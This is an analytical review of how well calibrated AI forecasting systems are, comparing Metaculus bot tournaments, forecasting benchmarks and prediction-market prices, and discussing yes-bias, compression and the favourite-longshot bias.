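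where b is the base rate. This is also the Brier skill score. The gap was 26 points for the bot and 44 for the professionals. If both were perfectly calibrated, and a third of the events happened, their Brier scores would be about 0.16 and 0.12. Metaculus attributed the professionals' lead to better discrimination, and the evidence for that is much stronger here than in the previous season.

Newer models don't explain the better calibration, because Metaculus had already run bots on GPT-4o and an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the third quarter. Godzin's prompt may have helped. It told the models that they had been overconfident in the past, that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve Yes, and that 0.5% is a very different forecast from 5%. The bot also forecast related questions together to keep their probabilities consistent. It ran the models eight times on each question, dropped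 the two most extreme answers and averaged the rest. However, this evidence comes from one bot rather than a controlled experiment, and Metaculus had deliberately asked more uncertain questions that season.

The bot's worst misses were forecasts that were too low, the opposite of the earlier team's. It gave five events probabilities between 12% and 23%, and all five happened. One of its best results came from a lucky mistake. It gave Nvidia a 3% chance of being the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, using a market value of $1.2 trillion when the real figure was $3.6 trillion. The professionals had the right figure and forecast 72%. Nvidia did not finish first, so the bot gained 124 points, which raised its average score over 96 questions by about a point.

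### Accuracy without calibration in 2025 and 2026

The overall gap widened in 2025 and had almost closed by spring 2026.

| Season | Shared questions | Bots' score (95% interval) | Score on yes-or-no questions | Calibration curve in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 113 | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 96 | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1.0) | −8.9 | Yes |
| First quarter 2025 | 96 | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) | −9.8 | No |
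| Second quarter 2025 | 93 | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) | −14.8 | No |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) | −2.5 | No |

Part of the change in 2025 came from the numerical and multiple-choice questions that Metaculus had added, according to Wilson and Bash's report on the first quarter. The bots scored −37.5 on the multiple-choice questions that quarter, but did about as well on yes-or-no questions as they had in 2024. The professionals may also have improved with practice as a team. Metaculus tracked a simple GPT-4o bot as a rough control, and it fell from fourth of 55 bots in the third quarter of 2024 to 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. This suggests that the other bots improved even as the gap to the professionals grew.

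The reports on these last three seasons give no calibration slope, intercept or measure of discrimination, and the head-to-head score cannot replace them. Suppose a forecaster says 29% whenever the true chance is 12%. Against a perfect opponent, this forecaster scores about −8. Another forecaster, who answers 30% or 70% at random when the true chance is 50%, scores about −9. A formula would correct the first forecaster's error, but the second forecaster needs better information. If either one's score rose to zero, we could not tell from the score which kind of error had been corrected.

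Calibration seems to have still been a problem in 2025. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that recalibrating the bots' forecasts from the first two quarters improved their Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. In a Metaculus survey after the second quarter, one bot maker called yes-bias "a major issue" and reported withholding every forecast above 50%, but this bot lost ground to others that answered those questions correctly. Another bot maker limited how high or low forecasts could go, to protect against occasional overconfidence. A third asked for forecasts to the nearest 1%, but the models generally answered in steps of 5 or 10 points, which are too coarse to express a 2% chance well.

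Metaculus published the forecasts and code for the second quarter of 2025, so an analyst could fit the missing regression. The estimate would be imprecise because the professionals and bots shared only 55 yes-or-no questions that quarter. Even if a calibrated team's forecasts had the ideal spread for estimating the slope, the uncertainty would be about ±0.4.

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports an interval for spring 2026 that is much narrower than the earlier ones, although the number of questions is similar. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the bots' score on a single question was about 57 points in the third quarter of 2024, 42 in the second quarter of 2025 and only 18 in spring 2026. This suggests that the bots' forecasts had become much more like the professionals'. If the bots had forecast 29% whenever the professionals correctly forecast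 12%, the standard deviation would have been about 36, so a difference that large was probably not typical by 2026. The inference is rough, because over a third of the questions were not yes-or-no questions, and it does not show whether the professionals were calibrated.

The bots may still have been more cautious than the professionals. Metaculus found that the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Suppose again that the bots forecast 10%, the professionals forecast 3%, and the true chance is 6%. The professionals win 94% of the time, yet the average difference between the two scores is almost zero. The two teams can therefore be nearly tied in accuracy even though the bots' forecasts are too high and the professionals' are too low. Bots that had better information on a few questions could also produce a similar record.

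The gap was even smaller in the most recent comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), where the bots scored −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and from the spring result. Individual professionals took six of the top ten places on the shared leaderboard, down from nine in spring. In the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to people and bots, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). By November, Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions. These comparisons measure accuracy, so a user deciding whether to lower a bot's 10% forecast to 3% still needs the bot's calibration slope.

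### Copying, selection and sample size

In spring 2026, the professionals had three days to answer each question, and the bots had only the last hour and a half of that period. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. These rules made it very hard for a bot to find the outcome or copy the professionals, but it could still look for other forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, seven of the 19 bot makers who completed Metaculus's survey said their bots checked similar Metaculus questions or prediction markets.

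The results are for systems built around language models, and these systems often change the models' forecasts. In the fourth quarter of 2024, only 22% of the winning bot makers Metaculus surveyed made no mathematical adjustment to the model's output. Most ran a model several times and took the mean or median. The team score combines forecasts from several such bots, so a slope fitted to the team's forecasts would not be the right correction for one answer from one model.

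The teams are also a small selection of the bots that entered. Wilson reports that in summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, while the top ten scored −0.26. An ordinary bot may therefore perform worse than the best ten.

The tournaments are also too small to study long shots, because each season has only around 100 shared questions, and fewer of those are yes-or-no. Pooling seasons would help, but it would mix different models, prompts and types of question.

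### The standard prompt

Metaculus also enters its own bots, which test the models themselves more directly. Each bot normally runs the same prompt five times on one model and submits a combined forecast. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional forecaster at a job interview. It includes the question, the resolution criteria and a news summary, and states that nothing has yet satisfied those criteria. The model must then write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, and one scenario each for No and Yes. The prompt also tells the model that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

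This advice could affect both the intercept and the slope. Many questions are about whether something new will happen, so the status quo is No and the advice should lower the forecast, which would reduce yes-bias. When the status quo is Yes, as with whether a minister will still be in office next month, the advice should raise the forecast. If the forecast is already on the status quo's side of 50%, the advice moves it further from 50% in both cases, so it could hide compression that would appear with a plainer prompt. It could also cause overconfidence in a period of rapid change. The request for a Yes scenario might have the opposite effect, by making an unlikely event seem more plausible.

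The tournament reports don't compare the prompt with a version that leaves out the status quo advice, so the size of these effects is unknown. Since every Metaculus bot receives much the same prompt, the comparison between models is still reasonably fair. But a model's calibration in the tournament may not hold when a user asks it a question without that prompt.

Advice about base rates has a related weakness, because the share of Yes answers varies. It was about a third in the fourth quarter of 2024, when Godzin's prompt gave it as 35%. Among all the yes-or-no questions in the bot tournament, it was 20% in the second quarter of 2025 and 33% in spring 2026. A bot whose forecasts averaged 35% in both of those seasons would have shown a strong yes-bias in the first and almost none in the second.

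The standard prompt had less direct influence on the latest team results. Three of the ten bots in the second-quarter 2025 team were Metaculus's own and used the prompt, but the spring 2026 team included no Metaculus bots. Other bot makers may still have kept some of the prompt's wording, because Metaculus publishes it as part of a template.

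## Why benchmark studies disagree about over- and underconfidence

Benchmarks include many more questions than the tournaments do, and several publish calibration figures, but their results conflict. One GPT-4 system from 2024 gave slightly compressed forecasts, calibration errors were small in a large 2025 benchmark, and every model in Nel's test was overconfident. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in the information the models were given. Models given news or a market price were mostly close to calibrated, while models given only the question tended to be overconfident. Some studies also call a forecast cautious because it is nearer 50% than a market's, but that doesn't show that the forecast is compressed.

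### Early tests with GPT-4

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament. On 23 yes-or-no questions, it did no better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Hedging on every question could produce that result, as could making bold forecasts that were often wrong. Schoenegger and Park tested whether GPT-4 favoured the middle of the scale, and their data did not support this. The sample is too small to show much more, because even if a calibrated model split its forecasts between 20% and 80%, 23 questions would leave the calibration slope uncertain by about ±0.7.

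The following year, in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) combined the forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions and found them about as accurate as a human crowd's. They also reported that the models leaned towards Yes, with an average forecast above 50% on questions that split almost evenly between Yes and No. This would be yes-bias rather than compression, but the evidence is weak because, with only 31 questions, the share that resolve Yes can shift by as much as 18 points by chance.

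In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a more elaborate system on a much larger sample of 914 questions from five forecasting platforms. The system searched for news published before a simulated forecast date. It then took three forecasts from GPT-4 and three from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on older questions, and combined the six with a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of extreme values. Its Brier score was 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd.

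This system's forecasts were slightly compressed. On a separate set of 840 questions, events it put near 0% happened less often than it forecast, and events it put near 100% happened more often. The compression must have been small, because Halawi and colleagues tried standard corrections and found no improvement. Their paper also gives a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.42, but this is almost certainly a misprint, perhaps for 0.042. An error of 0.42 would produce a reliability term of 0.176, nearly all of the system's Brier score.

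The researchers had also built some of the calibration into the system. They fine-tuned GPT-4 only on forecasts that had beaten the crowd, and to prevent overconfidence they discarded any that were more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to make the training target. One of the prompts told the model to check whether it was over- or underconfident. The result is therefore good evidence about this system but weak evidence about unmodified models. Ordinary models given only the question were not well calibrated, and most had Brier scores around 0.25 or worse.

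### Opposite results from the same exchange

Two studies from late 2025 used questions from Kalshi and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models and variants on its live benchmark, Prophet Arena, using 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. For each forecast, every model received the current Kalshi prices and the same news, which GPT-4o had found by searching the web. Expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.03 and 0.07 for 18 of the 23. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest, at 0.030, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, at 0.165. Kalshi's prices had an ECE of 0.069, higher than that of any of those 18 models.

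Nel reported errors from 0.120 to 0.395 on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025. The models saw each question and its resolution criteria but no news or market price. The mix-up between confidence in Yes and confidence in the model's own answer inflates some of these errors, GPT-5.2's most of all.

That mix-up is avoidable because Nel also published how often each model was wrong when it was more than 70%, 80% or 90% confident, treating a 10% chance of Yes as 90% confidence in No. Fitting the log odds of being right to the log odds of this confidence, with no intercept, gives a rough calibration slope for each model.

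| Model | Average confidence in its answer | Answers that were right | Approximate slope | Share of answers that were Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 0.6 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 0.6 | 32% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 0.4 | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 0.3 | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 0.3 | 24% |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.1 to ±0.2 if the questions are independent, so all five slopes are clearly below 1. Claude's slope also agrees with the estimate of about 0.5 from its ten published groups. Nel's main conclusion therefore still holds despite the mix-up, although GPT-5.2's fault is much smaller than its published errors suggest. The five models answered the same questions over the same 46 days, so their results are not independent confirmations.

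Prophet Arena's small errors are harder to interpret because ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The way markets are counted also matters. Each event contains an average of 53 yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that might win a championship. The ECE formula that Yang and colleagues give counts every market equally, whereas their Brier score gives each event equal weight. In the ECE, a championship with 30 teams would therefore contribute 29 markets that resolve No, and a model could forecast most of them at 1% or 2% with almost no effect on its ECE. A small ECE on such a set is weaker evidence of calibration between 20% and 80% than it would be on a set of separate questions.

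The paper reports that o3 was almost always right when it forecast below 10% or above 90%, so it was at most slightly overconfident at those extremes. DeepSeek-R1 had a Brier score of 0.303, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting 50%. Compression alone cannot produce a score above 0.25, because compressed forecasts stay on the correct side of 50% and therefore do better on average than a constant 50% forecast. DeepSeek-R1 must have been overconfident, strongly biased towards one answer, or bad at telling which events were more likely.

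### Cautious compared with what?

Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as conservative. They plotted forecasts against Kalshi's prices for markets that resolved Yes and found that most models gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a forecast close to 100%, even when the market price was that high.

This plot can't show whether the forecasts were compressed. Suppose a market gives half of the events a 90% chance and the rest 10%, a less informed model gives half of them 70% and the rest 30%, and both are perfectly calibrated. On the events that happen, the market's average forecast is 82% and the model's is 58%. The model looks underconfident, but it would become overconfident if its forecasts were as extreme as the market's without the market's information. A general lean towards No would also put the forecasts below the market's on this plot.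 Adding the markets that resolved No would help to rule that out.

The market was not perfectly calibrated either. If its prices were too extreme, a model that stayed nearer 50% may have been correcting them. This is possible here because most of the models had lower calibration errors than the market.

Halawi and colleagues' evidence for hedging has a similar weakness. Their system rarely gave low probabilities, even when the human crowd was below 5%, and they suspected that safety training had made it cautious. On questions where the crowd was within five points of 0% or 100%, they report that the system's accuracy was 7% higher but its Brier score was 0.04 worse. Picking the right side of 50% more often and still scoring worse would be a clear sign of compression. But if the comparison is with the crowd, the crowd must have been wrong on at least 6% of these questions, which doesn't fit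 their finding that the crowd was well calibrated. The system's slightly steep calibration curve is better evidence, because it compares the forecasts with outcomes.

Li and colleagues also call their 2026 results on Polymarket questions "hedged". Their evidence is that different Claude models tended to have large errors on the same events, with an average correlation of 0.75 after the training cutoff. Models that all stay near the base rate would produce such a correlation, but so would models that make the same confident mistakes.

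Li and colleagues' paper has no calibration curve, but it splits the Brier score for Claude Opus on events after the cutoff into a reliability term of 0.012 and a resolution term of 0.034. The typical gap between forecast and frequency was therefore about 11 points, and perfect recalibration could improve the score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Nel's groups for Claude Opus 4.5 give a similar reliability term of about 0.020, of which perhaps a third is sampling noise, and in that data the model was overconfident. Li and colleagues' figures are at least as compatible with overconfidence as with hedging.

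### News and market prices

The most convincing explanation for the disagreement is that some models had current information and others did not. Imagine a model that always answers either 80% or 20%, whatever it has read. With good news articles, it picks the right side 90% of the time, so its forecasts are compressed, with a calibration slope of 1.6. Without them, it is right 65% of the time, so the same forecasts are overconfident, with a slope of 0.45. To avoid both faults, a model would have to move towards the base rate when it lacked information and away from it when the evidence was strong.

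The Bridgewater system fits this account. Without news search, its Brier score was too high for compression alone to explain. With search, it did far better, and Alur and colleagues found that pushing its forecasts further from 50% helped. The results from Halawi and colleagues also fit, because their models were poorly calibrated without news and their full system was slightly compressed. But the full system also used fine-tuning and averaging. When the researchers gave GPT-4 news without fine-tuning it, its Brier score improved from 0.206 to 0.186, though they did not report how its calibration changed.

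Search can also leak the answers to past questions, so Metaculus distrusts claims of superforecaster-level accuracy based on tests on those questions. Partial leakage may explain some of the slight compression in the 2024 system's forecasts.

A market price probably matters even more than news. Yang and colleagues compared four conditions and found that models given only the price were nearly as accurate as models given both the price and news. News alone helped less. They reported Brier scores, so the effect on calibration is uncertain, but a model that stays close to a reasonably calibrated price will inherit most of that calibration.

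Kimi-K2 appeared in both Kalshi studies. Its ECE was 0.048 when it was given news and prices. In Nel's test, its average confidence was 12 points higher than its accuracy, so its ECE would be at least 0.12 even without the mix-up. This difference is large and in the expected direction, although the questions differed and the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

Seeing the market price doesn't guarantee calibration, as DeepSeek-R1's results show. The better models weren't simply copying the price, since their calibration errors were lower than the market's. But a good result on Prophet Arena applies to a model that can see a market price, and many questions that a company or government might ask have no market.

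### Averaging and reasoning effort

The studies that found compression also tended to average several forecasts. The 2024 system combined six and the Bridgewater system combines ten, whereas each forecast on Prophet Arena and in Nel's test came from one response. Averaging usually moves a forecast towards 50% when the individual forecasts disagree, so it could explain part of the difference.

In a small test of this on 100 events, Yang and colleagues averaged each model's answers to four wordings of the prompt. ECE barely changed, going from 0.020 to 0.024 for GPT-5 and from 0.046 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4. The four answers were already similar, partly because the models saw the same news and price each time. Averaging should matter more when the forecasts come from different models or different searches, which they did not test.

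Reasoning effort is a less promising explanation. Nel argued that longer reasoning makes calibration worse, because GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting had the largest calibration error. Much of that error came from the mix-up. Nel also compared models from different companies, which differ in many ways besides how long they reason.

Prophet Arena allows a better comparison because it ran some models at more than one reasoning setting. GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.036 with minimal reasoning to 0.042 with high reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.073 without reasoning to 0.067 with it. Neither change is large enough to explain a disagreement between studies. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 had a much larger error than V3 (0.165 against 0.061), but the two models also had different training. It is still unclear whether longer reasoning worsens calibration when models are not given a market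 price, where it could do more harm.

### The number each study records

How a researcher obtains a probability can change the result even when the model and the question stay the same. Yang and colleagues also asked models for a plain Yes or No ten times and used the share of Yes answers as the forecast. With this method, GPT-5's ECE rose from 0.020 to 0.071, and its Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.239. A model that would write "70%" might answer Yes all ten times, which would be recorded as 100%. The method therefore tends to create overconfidence not present in the model's stated probabilities. Rewording the prompt had much less effect, changing Brier scores by about 0.01 or less.

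They also tested for yes-bias by asking separately for the chance of Yes and the chance of No, which should add up to 100%. They averaged the first answer with 100% minus the second, which cancels any tendency to give a high number to whatever the prompt asks about. This lowered the ECE of four of the five models, with Claude Sonnet 4's falling from 0.046 to 0.028, and slightly raised GPT-5's. The researchers took this as evidence that models lean towards Yes.

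In Nel's test, Yes was the right answer 40% of the time, but the models chose it between 23% and 36% of the time. This doesn't prove a bias towards No, because a calibrated forecaster who gave every event a 40% chance would answer No every time. Still, those answers show no sign of the bias towards Yes that the 12-model study reported in 2024. Yes-bias seems to depend on the model, the wording and the questions, so subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast would be unwise.

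### Question mix and timing

The source of the questions can't fully explain the disagreement, since both 2025 studies used Kalshi and appeared within weeks of each other. Their mix of topics differed, with sports making up 76% of the events on Prophet Arena and 28% of Nel's questions. When Yang and colleagues reduced the share of sports to 25%, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128, and the market's from 0.188 to 0.149. The models' ranking didn't change, but they didn't report how the new mix affected calibration.

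Topic can matter more than the choice of model. For Claude Opus 4.1, Li and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sports, while the average scores of the four Claude models differed by less than 0.01. Some of the difference between topics reflects how predictable each one is. A slope fitted across all topics could also hide overconfidence on some and underconfidence on others, as it did for the political and weather markets that Le studied.

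Timing may also affect whether forecasts are over- or underconfident. On their tuning questions, Halawi and colleagues' system beat the crowd at the first three of five forecast dates and lost at the last two. They suggest that it kept hedging as the evidence became more decisive. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy: some models were ahead of the market long before an event resolved but behind it in the final hours. They excluded forecasts made in the last three hours.

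If a model reacts too weakly to late news, its forecasts could be calibrated a month before the deadline but compressed the day before. A benchmark that takes most of its forecasts near the deadline would then find more compression than one that takes them early. Comparing the slopes for early and late forecasts would be a simple way to test this, but none of these studies publishes them separately.

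### ForecastBench in 2026

ForecastBench has the most current results, but they measure accuracy rather than over- or underconfidence. It compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Karger and colleagues at first found these experts ahead of the best model. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017 Brier points and projected that models would catch up around November 2026.

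AI systems seem to have caught up with superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the top system, from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Wilson similarly reported a near-tie between bots and professionals in the summer 2026 Metaculus tournament.

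The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the models are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

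*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they had been given. As of 11 August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than they would have by repeating the price. None had beaten the price after correcting for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close.

Compression could cause such a loss, but so could overconfidence or random departures from the price. A user therefore can't tell from the standings which way to correct a model. None of the studies compared here includes a calibration curve or slope for a model released in 2026.

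### The studies compared

| Study | Conditions | Direction of the fault | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and Park | GPT-4; 23 tournament questions | Unclear; no sign of a preference for 50% | Very weak, because of the sample size |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 12 models combined; 31 questions | Lean towards Yes; slope unknown | Weak |
| Halawi and colleagues | GPT-4 system with news, fine-tuning and averaging; no crowd forecast shown; 914 test questions | Slight compression | Moderate for the system, weak for GPT-4 alone |
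| Yang and colleagues | 23 models and variants; news and price shown; no averaging; 1,367 events | Small errors, mostly of unknown direction; some lean towards Yes | Good on the size of the errors, weak on direction |
| Nel | Five models; no news or price; no averaging; 300 questions | Overconfidence in all five, with slopes of about 0.3 to 0.6 | Good for these conditions, but from one 46-day period |
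| Li and colleagues | Six models; no news or price; about 1,500 questions after the cutoff | Unknown, although the paper calls the forecasts hedged | Good on accuracy, none on direction |
| ForecastBench | Hundreds of entrants, some with search and averaging; price given on market questions | Unknown | Good on accuracy, none on direction |

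## Long shots, favourites and events with many outcomes

Several of these benchmarks compare models with market prices, but the favourite-longshot bias makes a price an imperfect measure of the true chance. The problem is worst for events with many outcomes, such as a championship, because most outcomes are long shots and small errors on each add up.

### Two explanations from the racetrack

In 1949, Griffith compared the odds on American horse races with the results and found that bettors put too much money on outsiders and too little on favourites. In 1977, Ali found the same pattern in more than 20,000 races, according to Qiu and Qiu (2026) in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*.

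The losses that Snowberg and Wolfers reported imply how often horses win at given odds. A winning bet at 100/1 returns $101 for each dollar staked. If bets at those odds lose 61% of the money staked, the horses win about 0.4% of the time (0.39 divided by 101), although the odds imply about 1%. The track's cut explains part of that gap, but the track also takes a cut of bets on favourites, which lose only 5.5%.

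Bettors may misjudge small chances, treating 0.4% as if it were nearly 1%, or they may judge the chances correctly and pay extra because they enjoy the prospect of a big win. Either explanation could produce the same prices for bets on single horses, so Snowberg and Wolfers looked at combination bets, such as naming the first two horses in order.

Suppose that bettors on single horses pay 12 cents for a 10% chance of a dollar and 2 cents for a 1% chance. A bet that combines two 10% chances, both of which must come in, also has a 1% chance of winning. If bettors like long odds, this bet should cost 2 cents, the same as any other 1% gamble. If they misjudge each 10% chance as 12% and multiply, it should cost 1.4 cents. Comparisons like this led Snowberg and Wolfers to favour misjudgement as the explanation.

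Misjudgement is also the only one of the two that could affect a model that states a probability without placing a bet.

Market prices can also be compressed because correcting them ties up traders' money. A trader who is sure that a 5-cent long shot will fail can buy No for 95 cents, but if the contract closes in a year, the trader waits a year to earn 5 cents. Few people will bother, so the long shot's price can stay too high even when traders know it is. Page and Clemen proposed an explanation of this kind in 2013 for prices on the InTrade exchange, where they found the bias only in contracts far from closing.

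### Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines 46,282 contracts that traded on Kalshi between 2021 and April 2025. It uses each contract's final price and, where possible, its price on each of the ten days before, which gives 313,972 prices counting both the Yes and the No side. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

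The large loss and the small profit can come from the same pricing error of three percentage points. If a 5-cent contract wins 2% of the time, its buyers lose 60% of their money on average. Those who take the other side pay 95 cents for a 98% chance of winning and gain about 3% on average.

Counting both Yes and No contracts makes it harder to tell compression from yes-bias. In an event with many contenders, most Yes prices are low. If traders overpaid for Yes on every contender, cheap Yes contracts would lose money and expensive No contracts would make money, just as they do under the favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce their results by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a small tendency to overstate low probabilities, which suggests that misjudgement is part of the cause. They also found some evidence that the bias is shrinking.

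Le fitted an intercept as well as a slope, so his estimates better separate the two faults. They also show how much the bias depends on the subject and on the time left before the contract closes. A slope above 1 means Kalshi's prices were too close to 50%.

| Subject | Final hour | 24 to 48 hours | 2 days to 1 week | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
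| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices are especially compressed. If the intercept is zero, a political contract priced at 10 cents a few days before closing has about a 1.8% chance of paying out. Le found the same compression on Polymarket, where the slope averaged 1.45 for politics, compared with 1.06 for both sports and cryptocurrency. On Kalshi, prices more than a month from closing were compressed in five of the six subjects, as expected from the cost of tying up money.

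Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe studied 588 million trades on Polymarket and found that the average return on long shots, meaning purchases below 10 cents, depended on how they weighted the data. Long shots lost 19% when weighted by the money spent, although the confidence interval includes zero. They lost 6% when every contract counted equally, but gained 4% when the researchers grouped related contracts into events and counted every event equally. Events with many contracts tended to have the worst returns on long shots, so they lower any average that counts contracts individually.

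Whether the researchers weighted by dollars or by contracts, long shots lost money in politics and cryptocurrency but made money in sports. The losses don't seem to come from a small group of habitual gamblers. The 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy long shots made 27% of the following month's purchases below 10 cents, and their returns were about the same as everyone else's.

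In weather markets, the largest error is in the prices of favourites. Qiu and Qiu examined Polymarket contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities, with 7 to 11 possible temperature ranges for each day's event. Six hours before the day's peak, ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. The overpricing of long shots peaked at about one point, two days ahead. Le's Kalshi slopes for weather are below 1 in the last 48 hours, so traders on both exchanges seem to become too sure of the favourite as the event approaches.

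### What a price can and cannot test

These errors are large enough to reverse a verdict on a model. The political contract priced at 10 cents has a real chance of 1.8%, so a model that answers 10% matches the market but overstates the probability more than fivefold. An answer of 2% would be nearly right, though it would look overconfident compared with the price.

Bookmakers' odds need adjusting before they can be read as probabilities. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, collected odds on a win, a draw and a loss for all 104 matches of the tournament. On average, the three implied probabilities added up to 105%, because the bookmaker's profit is built into the odds. Dividing each by the total brings the sum to 100%, but if the bookmaker takes more of its profit from long shots, the long shots' probabilities will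 still be too high.

A model with web access can pick up these errors along with the odds. Ding and colleagues gave four models a web search tool and asked each for its probabilities a day before every match. Each model's probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the bookmaker's at 0.97 to 0.99. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned betting odds in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities were still close to them. It may have reached similar numbers from team news or from articles whose writers had seen the odds, so a written explanation that doesn't mention the odds is poor evidence that the forecast is independent of them.

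An analyst testing a model's own judgement can block prediction market websites from its searches, as *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) did with GPT-5.1. An analyst who wants the best forecast will usually do better to keep the market price and adjust for the known bias in that subject at that length of time before the event. *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026) found that Polymarket's prices were more accurate than the models' forecasts for every model, prompt and market stage tested.

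### Do models overrate underdogs?

The World Cup forecasts seem at first to show favourite-longshot bias. All four models' top picks won more often than the models had forecast, by an average of about 7 to 12 percentage points, so the models gave too much probability to draws and underdogs.

However, chance alone can move the share of winning picks by about 9 points either way over 104 matches. The models also made the same pick in 92% of the matches, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The bookmaker's prices were off in the same direction. Teams priced at around 62% won 78% of the time, which Ding and colleagues attribute to a tournament with slightly fewer upsets than usual. The models' forecasts may have been compressed, but the shortage of upsets would explain the result just as well.

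The models could also place virtual bets of up to $100 on each match, so their bets could reveal a preference for long odds. Claude Opus 4.8 bet against the bookmaker's most likely outcome in 58% of its bets and lost 18% of the money it staked. Grok did so in 5% of its bets and made a 10% profit on its stakes. Since the two models gave similar probabilities, Claude's betting could look like a gambler's preference for outsiders.

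Slight compression would have the same effect even if the model had no preference for risk. Suppose the odds imply 55% for the favourite and 20% for the underdog, and a model forecasts 52% and 23%. By the model's forecasts, a bet on the favourite loses about 5% on average and a bet on the underdog gains 15%. A model that chose bets by expected return would keep backing underdogs because of an error of only three points. Anyone who uses a model's forecasts to choose bets or investments should therefore expect its small errors on long shots to determine many of the choices.

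The evidence on forecasts below 10% is mixed. Claude Opus 4.5 underrated long shots in Nel's test, while Yang and colleagues found o3 almost always right in that range. The 2024 Metaculus bot team made far fewer forecasts below 20% than the professionals did.

The o3 result is still compatible with a favourite-longshot bias. If a model's forecasts below 10% average 5% and the events happen 2% of the time, the model predicts the right outcome 98% of the time but overstates the risk two and a half times. A single group from 0% to 10% hides this error. Prophet Arena has 72,136 yes-or-no markets, most of them in events with many contenders, so its data could probably support narrower groups, such as below 1%, 1% to 3% and 3% to 10%.

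### When the parts exceed the whole

Analysts can also look for overrated long shots before outcomes are known, by checking whether the probabilities of related events add up. In its third-quarter 2024 tournament, Metaculus asked separate questions about the chance that the total value of all cryptocurrencies on a certain date would exceed $1.5 trillion, exceed $2 trillion, or fall between the two figures. The last two chances must add up to the first. Liptay reports that the professionals' two parts added up to 1.02 times the whole on average, while the bot team's added up to 1.24 times. Most individual bots did considerably worse than the team.

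The same tournament split multiple-choice questions into a separate yes-or-no question for each option. According to Metaculus, the bots' probabilities for the options of one original question often added up to more than 150%.

Liptay interprets the 1.24 as scope neglect, a failure to account for how much a question covers. A forecaster who answered 40% to all three cryptocurrency questions would give the two parts a total of 80%, twice the 40% given to the whole. Compression is a milder version of the same error, because it raises small probabilities by a larger proportion than large ones. Yes-bias can also push the total above 100%.

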